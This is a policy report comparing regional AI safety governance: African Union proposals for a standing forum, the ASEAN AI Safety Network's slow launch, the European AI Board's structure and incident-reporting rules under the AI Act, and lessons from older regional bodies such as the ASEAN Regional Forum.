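Organisers could add a day on safety and security to the AI for Africa Conference at little cost. That would help researchers and regulators meet, but governments would probably be reluctant to discuss a failure in their own systems in front of companies and lenders. They would need a closed session for officials, with someone responsible for following up.

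The Assembly also asked the Commission for a roadmap on AI and digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that online public services run on. The roadmap should cover skills, data, computing power and public uses of AI, "with appropriate safeguards". Somebody will have to decide what those safeguards are and whether governments apply them, which is another task a forum could be given.

At the same summit, the heads of state made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the Union's champion for AI and digital health. A champion is a national leader who promotes a subject among other leaders. The Assembly also appointed a champion on humanitarian response in February 2026, and directed the Commission to support him and report regularly on progress. With similar support, the AI champion could take a proposal for a forum directly to other heads of state.

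However, a champion cannot replace permanent staff. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questions whether the Union has the institutions to turn this leadership into binding, lasting policy. Abiy also leads the Ethiopian government, whose AI institute briefed the Council in April 2026. Ethiopia's interest could bring the forum money and attention, but other states might object if the forum seemed to belong to its host country.

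Money would be a problem for any new body. The Assembly noted that member states paid for only 24% of the Union's programme budget, against a target of 75%. It called a special meeting of foreign and finance ministers, to be held by November 2026, on improving the Union's finances. A forum without a place in the regular budget would probably depend on foreign donors, which would be especially awkward if it had to assess AI systems from the donors' countries.

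### Possible hosts and their overlaps

Several bodies could host a forum or claim part of its work.

| Body | Present role in AI | Main difficulty as host |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's peace and security department | Leads on the Advisory Group | Most safety problems in health, finance and public services fall outside its field |
| Commission's infrastructure and energy department | Holds the technology portfolio and helped convene the Advisory Group | Has less direct contact with security agencies |
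| African Union Development Agency, known as AUDA-NEPAD | Drafts guidelines on responsible AI and trains officials in AI regulation | Its main task is development |
| Africa AI Council | Coordinates AI policy among Smart Africa's members | Sits outside the Union, and Smart Africa does not include every African Union state |
| The Union's AI champion | Promotes AI among heads of state | Depends on one leader and needs staff from elsewhere |
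| Proposed African AI authority | None | Has no mandate |

The last of these comes from a peace and security forum in Lomé, Togo, where Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso, called for one continental body to set standards, coordinate technical help and respond quickly when AI threatens security. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* warns that such a body could end up issuing advice it cannot enforce, or become too slow to keep up with the technology. The Lomé forum publicized the idea but could not create an African Union institution.

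AUDA-NEPAD and the Commission already act as joint secretariat for another expert body, the High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies. In February 2026 the Assembly called the panel a key advisory mechanism and listed AI among the priority technologies it had identified. The Union therefore has two expert groups that can advise on AI, one through its peace and security work and one through its development work. A forum could take evidence from both, provided its mandate named them and the two groups agreed on who covered what.

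The overlap is already visible in preparations for global negotiations. In 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) organised a regional consultation to prepare for the Geneva dialogue on AI governance. According to UNECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa*, a director from a third African Union Commission department, responsible for education, science and technology, helped close the consultation. On 7 September the African Union Commission brought African ambassadors together in Geneva to coordinate positions on digital technology and AI, according to an opinion article in iAfrica. Meanwhile, the Advisory Group was working on a Common African Position.

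These efforts need not conflict, since ambassadors can use a text that experts have prepared. However, *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) warns of policy fragmentation within the Union and calls for a single AI governance framework across its institutions.

The Assembly has asked for a wider agreement on the division of labour between the Union, the Regional Economic Communities and member states, to be adopted in January 2027. The agreement could settle who coordinates national rules and who represents Africa abroad, but not necessarily which Commission department leads on AI. The Advisory Group's founding request partly solved this problem by making one department responsible and requiring it to work with another. A forum could do the same, with the infrastructure department leading if most of the forum's work concerned civilian uses.

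AI was also one of four topics at a joint retreat that the Peace and Security Council and its European Union counterpart opened in Addis Ababa on 5 November 2026 (allAfrica, 2026). The two councils discuss peace and security every year, which gives African governments a regular opportunity to raise AI with Europe. These talks do not give the 40 African Union states outside the Council a place to discuss AI safety among themselves.

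### How close the Advisory Group is to a standing forum

The Advisory Group already has much of what a new forum would need, including a secretariat, an organ that receives its advice and a term long enough to plan ahead. The main thing it lacks is government members. If criminals used cloned voices to defraud mobile payment customers in ten countries, the group could describe the fraud in a report and recommend a response, but it could not bring together officials from those countries who have the authority to share evidence or agree on a common warning.

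The group's remit is also narrower than AI safety. It covers disinformation, cybersecurity and military AI, but would not clearly cover an AI system that misread hospital scans. Dersso and Habu want the Council itself to give more attention to autonomous weapons, job losses and facial recognition. Some of these issues affect peace, but labour ministries and data protection authorities would have to deal with many of them.

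A regular timetable would be easier to provide. The known meetings of March and December 2025 were nine months apart, and the Union's summary gives an interval for reports but not for meetings. The Commission could publish a calendar, return to reports every six months and ask each government to name a focal point. These steps would make the group more useful even if the Union never created a forum.

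Adding 55 government delegates to the expert group would make it slower and less frank. It would be better to keep the experts as advisers and create a separate body of national officials to receive their reports and decide what to do about them. The two bodies could share a secretariat, which would save money and make it harder for the officials to ignore the experts.

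## The ASEAN AI Safety Network from declaration to secretariat

ASEAN's leaders have gone further than the African Union's by creating, at least on paper, a regional AI safety body. The digital ministers approved the project in January 2025, the leaders declared the network that October, and Malaysia's digital minister has said that its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur. When the leaders met again in Manila in November 2026, there was still no public sign that the network had started work.

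### From project to declaration

The network began as a Malaysian project. In January 2025, at the start of Malaysia's year as its chair, ASEAN's digital ministers met in Bangkok and endorsed five projects for Malaysia to lead. One was a declaration establishing the network, according to Twentytwo13's *Building safer digital environment among key takeaways for Malaysia*. The network would support research on AI safety, encourage governments and companies to use AI responsibly, and help make safety practices compatible across the region.

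In ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), the ministers also confirmed that the digital senior officials lead on AI, and told the Working Group on AI Governance to support them on safety, laws and standards. They encouraged ASEAN bodies in other fields to consult the same officials about AI projects. Malaysia therefore knew who had to approve its proposal. In the African Union, by contrast, three Commission departments and a development agency work on AI.

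Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members. It worked through a technology policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a press release from MyDIGITAL, the government corporation that hosts the centre. By August Malaysia was leading the drafting of the declaration, according to ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn's *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (2025). ASEAN (2025) announced that the digital senior officials had endorsed the study and the declaration at a retreat that ended on 9 October. The leaders adopted the declaration on 26 October.

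The process took nine months. One government did much of the preparation, and senior officials had already approved the text when it reached the leaders. Malaysia had also listed the network among its priority economic results for the year, and it chaired the summit that adopted the declaration. The chair passed to the Philippines for 2026, so Malaysia no longer had that advantage when the network's powers and funding had to be settled.

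### What the leaders agreed

The network is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary for civil society groups. *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy database, also describes it as voluntary. Members keep control of their own rules, while ASEAN encourages them to follow regional principles and international standards. A government can therefore take part without accepting a legal duty to change its laws or report incidents to its neighbours.

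CADE lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, bringing different disciplines together and supporting national and regional safeguards. The list does not include testing AI models or collecting incident reports. If ministers keep to this list, the network will be closer to a standing forum than to a testing institute, although a shared research programme could lead to joint tests.

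The declaration names many possible partners, including other ASEAN bodies, companies, universities and civil society groups. It also names ASEAN's dialogue partners, which are outside powers with formal ties to the organisation, such as Japan and China. CADE welcomes the inclusion of civil society groups as a sign that they will contribute to policy rather than only observe. But the declaration does not guarantee them a seat at any particular meeting, which will depend on the network's operating rules.

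The leaders left ministers to settle those rules and a "sustainable funding model". Malaysia has to coordinate the work and submit a formal proposal to the digital ministers for endorsement. ASEAN founded its human rights body in the same two stages. Splitting the decision this way makes it easier for leaders to agree, because they can support AI safety without first deciding who pays or how far the staff can press a reluctant government.

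### The reporting line

The network is supposed to support both the digital senior officials and the working group. Ministers clarified the order of authority in January 2026 in ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which put the working group in the lead on policy harmonisation and joint safety efforts and called the network one of several "supporting mechanisms". According to the ministers' joint statement (ASEAN, 2026), the working group is also ASEAN's contact point on AI for outside governments and industry.

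A finding by the network would therefore probably go from the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur to the working group, which would consider what it means for policy. It would then follow the usual route through the digital senior officials to their ministers, who meet about once a year. If it needed the leaders' approval, it would go on to the Economic Community Council and the Summit. The operating rules could instead let the network report directly to the senior officials. Either route would suit a yearly report or a draft guide but would be too slow for an urgent warning. If the network learned in February that fraudsters were using a new voice-cloning tool in several countries, the digital ministers might not meet for another eleven months.

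ASEAN already has a faster channel for warnings about cyberattacks. Its regional computer emergency response team runs a platform for sharing information on threats, and ASEAN says all its members and the ASEAN Secretariat had joined the platform by January 2026. It could also carry warnings about AI-assisted fraud or attacks on AI systems. It would be less suitable for warnings about a hospital AI system that misreads scans, because the people who need those warnings work in health ministries.

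### The secretariat in Kuala Lumpur

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced the secretariat's location on 17 January 2026, the day after the Hanoi meeting, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The ministers' joint statement confirms members' commitment to putting the network into operation but gives no location, budget or starting date. Malaysia had said in October that it envisaged hosting a permanent secretariat.

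Under this model, one member houses the staff who serve all the others. This can save time because the host can lend offices and officials before the members agree on a shared budget. But if the host's ministry employs the staff, they have to satisfy both a national minister and a regional body. This could become difficult if they had to report on a failure in one of the host government's AI systems. The operating rules could reduce the problem by letting the digital senior officials appoint the head of the secretariat and by bringing in staff from other members.

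ASEAN also has a fund that could pay for some of the work. The ministers revised the terms of the ASEAN ICT Fund in Hanoi and renamed it the ASEAN Digital Fund. The fund had already supported a series of discussions on AI between governments and companies. Permanent salaries would probably need a steadier source than project funding.

The network has missed its first expected starting date. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that the rollout would begin by early 2026. By December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gave the launch date only as 2026. On 18 July 2026, the Secretary-General told a meeting in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). ASEAN evidently regards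 the leaders' declaration as a decision to create the network, which it has yet to formally establish.

The network does not seem to have been launched at the Manila summit, which ended on 17 November 2026. Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed as Marcos hands chairship*, a partly automated news round-up, covers agreements on online scams, digital trade and space but does not mention the network. It reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a separate Japan-ASEAN partnership on AI safety and security. The round-up may have missed a launch, and the Secretary-General's deadline was still six weeks away, but there was no public sign of terms of reference, a budget or appointed staff.

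The next obvious opportunity is the digital ministers' meeting in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei, in January 2027, since those ministers have to endorse Malaysia's proposal. The World Bank's 2026 work plan with ASEAN already includes collaboration with the network, and Japan may want to run part of its new partnership through it. Outside partners like these could supply money and expertise, but if they arrive before the members have agreed on a work programme, their interests may determine the first projects.

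ASEAN took nine months to move from an approved project to a declaration, and more than a year later it had not announced a working body. The African Union's small Advisory Group was meeting after nine months. Governments can agree on a declaration quickly when it postpones decisions about powers and money. The network has published no work, so it is not yet known whether it will make anyone safer. An early test would be whether a government changes a rule, or stops using a faulty system, after a warning from another member.

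### Closer policies without binding rules

ASEAN was trying to align its members' AI policies before it planned the network. Its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics set out common principles. In January 2025 its digital ministers approved the Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 and an expansion of the guide to cover generative AI.

The Roadmap is more practical than the guides. ASEAN (2025) divides it into general actions, on subjects such as skills, fairness and regional cooperation, and targeted actions, including internal governance, risk monitoring and training people who use AI in decisions. An annex provides a method for assessing readiness, which is useful because governments in the region are starting from very different points. Kao expects the network to help put the Roadmap into effect. That role would give the secretariat a ready-made programme of work if ministers wanted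 one.

Guidance can bring national policies closer together because copying takes less work than starting from nothing. A ministry with two AI specialists may borrow most of its national policy from an ASEAN guide, and if its neighbours do the same, their policies will resemble each other. Companies that operate in several countries also have reason to want similar rules. In November 2026, the ASEAN Banking Council endorsed the next phase of a project on a common approach to AI governance, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026). The banks want to reduce the differences between national rules that make it harder to use AI across borders, and they plan to align their roadmap with ASEAN's working group.

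This suggests the working group can influence people outside government, although the banks have so far agreed only to write a plan. Banking is also a favourable case, because banks already have regulators, compliance staff and regional associations. The sellers of a cheap medical chatbot may have none of these and could ignore the guides with few consequences.

Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) points out that the guides cannot override national law and that each government can adopt as much of them as its capacity allows. Most ASEAN members have chosen voluntary approaches at home too. At a dialogue reported by The ASEAN Magazine, Indonesian and Malaysian officials explained that governments were still learning how different sectors use AI. Voluntary approaches make early coordination easier, since a government with no AI law has nothing to amend. Coordination will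 become harder as members legislate separately, and Malaysia is already preparing an AI governance bill.

### What the Digital Economy Framework Agreement adds

ASEAN has a binding agreement that covers AI. Its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in September 2023, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). It is ASEAN's first legally binding agreement on the digital economy as a whole, and it also covers data flows, electronic payments and cybersecurity. It takes effect in mid-May 2027, 180 days after signing.

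The agreement appears to require cooperation on AI more than common safety rules. In September 2026, Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, spoke of "cooperation on AI and emerging technologies". He said ASEAN agreements on AI usually fall under economic and technical cooperation, which tends to mean training workers. Members would negotiate the specific projects once the agreement was in force, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026). The agreement could therefore require governments to work together on AI without requiring any of them to test a model or report an incident.

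The agreement also covers the protection of source code, which could affect safety more directly, according to CNA's *ASEAN set to sign landmark regional digital economy framework agreement* (2026). In trade agreements, such clauses usually stop governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of selling in their market, often with exceptions for regulators and courts. Unless the exceptions are broad enough to let a regulator inspect a suspect AI system, companies would have a legal argument for refusing. Anyone writing the network's operating rules should check the exceptions before planning tests that need more than ordinary access to a product.

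The Asian Development Bank plans to pledge up to $5 billion by 2030 to help implement the agreement, according to The Business Times' *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*. The bank's president, Masato Kanda, thinks a lack of projects worth investing in is a bigger obstacle than a lack of capital. A safety secretariat might get some of this money by proposing a specific project, such as testing the AI that screens cross-border payments for fraud, but it would be less likely to get money for general running costs.

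### Criticisms and replies

The network depends heavily on Malaysia, which proposed it, studied its feasibility, offered to host it and has to draft the plan for its powers and funding. If Malaysia lost interest, the other members would have no other secretariat to rely on. Malaysia is also changing which bodies handle AI. In July 2026, the government replaced its National AI Office, which was less than two years old, with a state company called AI Malaysia Berhad, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. The government announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute on the same day. Either body could plausibly run the regional secretariat, and choosing between them may take time.

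A permanent host provides continuity, however, because each new chair of ASEAN has its own priorities. The Philippines used its year to prepare a leaders' declaration on AI for small businesses, and Singapore plans to concentrate on economic integration and outside partners in 2027. Malaysia can keep working on safety throughout. Its new institute is due to carry out safety assessments and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and it could do this for neighbours that have no testers. Other members could help the network survive a change of policy in Kuala Lumpur by paying part of the secretariat's costs and lending it staff.

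The network's scope is also unclear. Its announced tasks are much broader than those of the testing institute its name suggests. When Gobind presented the project in January 2025, they included research and harmonised standards, according to *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025), a commentary from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia. A year later he described a platform for training, preparing regulators and developing safeguards, as Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reported.

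The declaration's vague scope probably made it easier to sign. A government that already tests AI may want joint evaluations, while one with hardly any specialists may want training, and both could find what they wanted in the text. But a small secretariat cannot do everything the declaration lists. Ministers could limit its first years to a few tasks with deadlines, such as a training course and a shared register of AI incidents.

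Modern Diplomacy makes the more basic criticism that voluntary guides will not bring governments into line on problems such as AI-powered disinformation. It calls for regional regulation, which would give members collective leverage against misuse. ASEAN works by consensus, so any member could block such a rule. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement shows that members can accept binding commitments, but they needed more than three years to negotiate and sign it.

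Governments are still learning about AI, as the officials explain, and this is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules but a weaker one to avoid simple procedural duties. A government does not need to understand how a model works to name a contact person or to tell its neighbours that an AI system has caused serious harm. Members could add these duties to the network's operating rules, even if only as political promises, without waiting for a regional AI law.

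Uneven capacity may be harder to deal with. The ASEAN Magazine reports that government agencies lack staff with AI expertise. A small ministry may have to send the same official to the working group, the network and talks on the digital agreement. MyDIGITAL says every member will be able to take part in the network's programmes, but carrying out that intention will require a budget for travel and training.

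The network could follow the digital agreement, which lets members that are ready start a project and others join later. A few governments with testing staff could begin by evaluating AI systems in Malay, Thai or Vietnamese and share their methods with the rest. These governments would then have the most influence over methods that every member might later use. To keep this fair, the other members would need a say in which systems to test first and places for their own staff on the testing teams.

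## The European AI Board as a forum founded by binding law

The European Union already has the kind of body that the African Union and ASEAN are still working towards. Each of the 27 member states has a seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its tasks. The Board held eight official meetings between September 2024 and the end of June 2026. It advises and coordinates but cannot give orders to companies or governments. Those powers belong to national regulators and the European Commission, the EU's executive.

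The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. A company that sells a recruitment system in Portugal and Poland therefore has to meet the same requirements in both, which ASEAN's voluntary guides cannot guarantee.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its chapter on governance only applied a year later. By then the Board was already meeting. It held a preparatory meeting in June 2024 and its first official one on 10 September, according to Agence Europe's *AI Board holds first orientation meeting*. Officials therefore had almost a year to organise themselves and comment on draft guidelines before the Board's legal tasks formally began.

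### Seats, votes and sub-groups

*Article 65*, the European Commission's online text of the law, including the amendments of July 2026, sets the rules on membership. Each state appoints one representative for three years and can renew the appointment once. The representative must have enough authority at home to contribute to the Board's work, act as the country's single contact point and help its regulators apply the Act consistently. These conditions are meant to prevent delegates from attending without the authority to speak for their countries, a common problem in international bodies.

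Governments can choose almost any public official to represent them on the Board, according to a passage from the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66*. A European Commission attendance list shows that most states sent ministries, including Sweden's finance ministry, while Spain sent its AI supervision agency. A ministry can usually make commitments for its government more easily than a regulator can, but a regulator is likely to know more about individual cases.

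One of the state representatives chairs the Board. Poland chaired in March 2025 and Cyprus in March 2026, each while holding the six-month rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. The chair therefore seems to change much more often than the members do.

The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block them. These rules determine how the Board votes on other matters. In practice, members look for agreement. At the third meeting, they adopted the agenda, a plan for joint work and the terms of reference of several sub-groups by consensus, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

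The EU's data protection supervisor attends the Board as an observer, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which apply much of the EU's single-market law without being members. Digital Watch reported in *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* that Moldova had also become an observer by the eighth meeting. Observers can prepare for rules they may later have to apply, but they cannot vote on them.

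Much of the Board's detailed work takes place in sub-groups. The law requires two permanent sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products already on sale, and one for the authorities that approve and monitor independent product assessors. The Board can add others. In September 2025 the Commission asked member states' ambassadors to nominate people for a sub-group on transparency, according to the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025). The Commission was starting work on guidelines and a code on the same subject, so the specialists could comment while the texts could still be changed.

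The Board "shall advise and assist" the Commission and member states, according to *Article 66*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's reprint of the law. Under the article, the Board "may" share expertise, help regulators coordinate and issue opinions on its own initiative, but it is not required to do any of them.

### The secretariat and the outside advisers

The Commission's AI Office serves as the Board's secretariat. It calls meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. The Office also enforces part of the AI Act, so the Board is supposed to advise on the work of an office that it depends on for its papers and timetable.

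The staff in this arrangement know the subject well, but its drawback appeared at the March 2025 meeting, when several members asked the Commission to consult governments more and give them longer to reply. Members also accepted one representative's proposal for a sub-group to review the Board's rules. A secretariat inside an executive can work, but members need the right to put items on the agenda and enough time to read drafts.

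Two other bodies provide outside advice. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*, a law firm's copy of the governance rules, includes the articles on both.

| Body | Who takes part | Main work | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative per state | Advises the Commission and states, and helps national regulators coordinate | None |
| AI Office | Commission staff | Serves the Board, and supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems | Inspections, orders and fines |
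| Market surveillance authorities | National regulators | Supervise most other AI systems | Inspections, orders and fines under EU and national law |
| Advisory forum | Companies, civil society groups, academics and standards bodies | Gives technical advice to the Board and Commission | None |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | Advises on general-purpose models and warns the AI Office about serious risks | None |

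General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of the companies that develop AI and, like the experts on the African Union's Advisory Group, do not represent governments. The advisory forum's members instead represent the people who build AI systems or are affected by them.

Both bodies were still being organised at the Board's March 2025 meeting, where members heard about the call for panel members and the plans for the forum. The Commission established the forum on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act Advisory Forum*, almost 21 months after the Board's first official meeting.

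### Following one incident through the system

Suppose a German company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. In Dublin, it puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, and the caller dies. The AI Act classes this kind of software as high-risk, along with many systems used in recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure.

The company has to report the death to the market surveillance authority in Ireland, where it happened. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires it to report as soon as it establishes or suspects that its software caused the death, and no later than ten days after learning of the incident. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

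It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before changing the software in a way that could hide the cause. The Irish authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which could include ordering the product off the market. It must also notify the Commission immediately, even if it decides to do nothing. These notifications go through the EU's existing alert system for dangerous products, which can pass warnings to regulators in other countries.

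The article on incidents gives the Board no part in this process. The Board's market surveillance sub-group could compare the Dublin case with similar ones elsewhere, and the Board could recommend that regulators treat them alike. It could not determine the cause, order a recall or fine the company. The EU's board for online platforms is more involved in individual cases. It gave the Commission its views on preliminary findings about TikTok and four pornographic platforms, according to the European Commission's *Press statement European Board Digital Services*.

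If the German company built its software on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office instead, under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The AI Office must promptly inform the regulator in the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which in this example is Germany. The new paragraph does not expressly require the AI Office to tell Ireland, where the caller died. A region that writes its own reporting rules should require that regulators in both countries be informed.

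National regulators can ask the AI Office to examine a company under its supervision. The AI Office has to reply within four months and say whether it intends to use its powers, giving reasons if it does not. If it acts, it can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. To make a company comply, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

If a hospital AI system misread scans, its manufacturer would usually report the failure through yet another route. European medical device law has its own incident reporting, so under the AI Act the manufacturer would report only breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. This avoids two reports on the same injury, but a body looking only at AI Act reports would miss many medical failures.

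The system is still largely untested. The reporting article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies have hardly anything to report under it. The Commission also missed the law's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance and published a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that will let regulators spot harmful patterns. Whether the system works will depend on how many companies report and how quickly regulators compare cases.

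### What the Board has done so far

On 1 August 2025, the Board and the European Commission confirmed that companies developing general-purpose models could use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Commission. This was the Board's most important decision. Independent experts had written the code, and governments assessed it before the advisory forum existed.

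The Board has also endorsed answers to common questions about how the AI Act fits with medical device law. One of its sub-groups wrote them with the EU's coordination group on medical devices. This is modest work, but manufacturers and regulators save time when the answer is the same in Lisbon and Warsaw. At its eighth meeting, the Board reviewed the final version of a second voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content.

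AI safety takes up only part of the Board's time. In March 2025 the AI Office's safety team briefed members on recent technical developments, and the minutes record "keen interest" in closer cooperation. The same meeting also covered investment plans, penalties, standards and communication with companies. A year later, the seventh meeting covered national AI strategies and the EU's plan for AI investment, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Governments that want a forum to focus on safety would have to reserve time for it in the mandate.

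The Digital Omnibus changed the Board's tasks but not its membership or structure. The Board must now adopt recommendations on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The Commission must also take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when writing guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale.

The Board, however, lost some influence over codes for general-purpose models. Under the original law, it assessed these codes jointly with the Commission, as it did in 2025. Now the Commission assesses them and must consider the Board's opinion. The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. These changes moved power towards the Commission, although national regulators kept responsibility for areas such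 as critical infrastructure and most AI in regulated products.

### Late regulators and unnamed governments

Binding law did not make member states ready on time. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". This is strong evidence because the governments in the Council were admitting a failure that was partly their own.

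Ireland, for example, established its national AI Office only at the end of July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026), almost a year after the EU's governance rules began to apply. The office coordinates existing regulators, including the central bank and the data protection commission, and will keep a public register of serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework*. The arrangement looks thorough, but a company would have had trouble finding this central contact a few months earlier.

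The Board knew about such problems. In March 2025 its members described shortages of money and technical experts. That October the Commission briefed them on its preparations for the Digital Omnibus, according to ERTICO's *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act*. Regular meetings let governments anticipate the delay, but the Board had no money or staff to lend them. It also could not change the deadlines, because that took another EU law.

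The Board discloses much less about its disagreements than about its meetings. The Commission publishes agendas, attendance lists and minutes in a public register, but the minutes usually refer to "several" members rather than naming them. Representatives agreed in March 2025 that anyone who wanted their position on record would have to say so. A voter can therefore learn that some governments wanted longer consultations, but not whether their own government did.

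At the same meeting, staff from two European Parliament committees asked to become observers, and the Board postponed a decision. According to the European Parliament, its own working group on the AI Act has discussed the Omnibus with the head of the AI Office. The group lets elected politicians question the Commission, but it doesn't let them hear what national governments tell each other on the Board.

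At the leaders' first summit on AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Estonia and Finland called for a new EU initiative on the technology's risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). At least two members apparently think the existing arrangements are incomplete.

### What other regions could copy

A body without the power to make law could copy much of the Board's design. The African Union could give each of its 55 members a seat, held by a named representative for a fixed term, and ask governments to choose people who can speak for their regulators. Sub-groups would suit a large membership, because health officials could discuss medical AI without taking time from people who work on fraud. The separation between scientists and government delegates is also worth copying, preferably with the scientists in place before the first major decision.

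The duty to report incidents is harder to transfer. In the EU, one law binds companies in 27 countries. The Council can pass such a law by a qualified majority, so the law can bind a government that voted against it, and the Commission can take a state to court for failing to apply it. ASEAN has no comparable powers, so each member would have to put the duty into national law. Members could also begin by sharing the reports that their banks, hospitals and cyber agencies already receive.

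The Board's advice also carries weight because the Commission and national regulators can act on it. An identical board in Addis Ababa or Kuala Lumpur would send its opinions to governments that could leave them unanswered. Founders could reduce this problem by copying the AI Office's four-month deadline. Ministers would then have four months to accept each recommendation or publish their reasons for rejecting it.

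## Four older regional bodies and what became of them

Most regional bodies cannot rely on a law like the AI Act, so their agreements matter only if governments choose to act on them. Four older bodies have had very different success in getting governments to act. The ASEAN Regional Forum has held security talks since 1994 but has made little progress towards the conflict prevention its founders planned. Africa's public health agency grew from a technical institution into a body that can declare an emergency. In eastern and southern Africa, a group of governments inspects its members' defences against money laundering and publishes the results. A programme to harmonise African medicines rules led to a continental agency, but only after about 15 years.

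### Dialogue: the ASEAN Regional Forum

The ASEAN Regional Forum's 18 founding participants, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, first met in Bangkok in July 1994. Emmers and Tan explain in *The ASEAN Regional Forum and Preventive Diplomacy* (2009) that ASEAN wanted to keep the United States engaged in the region and draw China into regular diplomacy.

The forum's founding text is a 1995 concept paper, not a treaty. In it, ASEAN planned three stages. Participants would first build confidence, for example by telling each other about their military plans. They would then practise preventive diplomacy, which means stepping in before a dispute becomes a war. Eventually they would set up mechanisms for resolving conflicts.

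The concept paper ruled out voting and, for the near future, a secretariat. Participants decide by consensus and move "at a pace comfortable to all". Ministers meet once a year. Between meetings, officials work on disaster relief, terrorism and crime, maritime security, disarmament and digital security, with ASEAN and outside countries sharing the chair. In June 2004, ASEAN added a support unit to its own secretariat, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's directory. The forum also has a fund for voluntary contributions. If the chair convenes a group of participants to help in a crisis, those countries pay for the group's work, under terms of reference from the ASEAN Regional Forum (2023).

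Participants soon disagreed over the move to preventive diplomacy. According to Emmers and Tan, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia wanted early warning systems, fact-finding missions and a chair who could mediate. China, Myanmar and Vietnam wanted to agree on a definition first, and feared interference in their internal affairs. Participants did not adopt a definition until 2001. It covers only disputes between states, and any state directly involved can block action by withholding consent.

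China and other cautious participants had already weakened the final stage. In 1995 ministers replaced "conflict-resolution mechanisms" with "elaboration of approaches to conflicts", a phrase that *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015) calls meaningless.

Ministers adopted a work plan on preventive diplomacy in 2011, and two years later they divided the preventive diplomacy stage into three phases. The first would consist of training and sharing information, and "should not touch on issues that may be uncomfortable to participants" (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2013). Mediation would come in the final phase, and only by invitation. In July 2026, 31 years after the concept paper, ministers adopted the *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2026), under which confidence-building is still "the main task".

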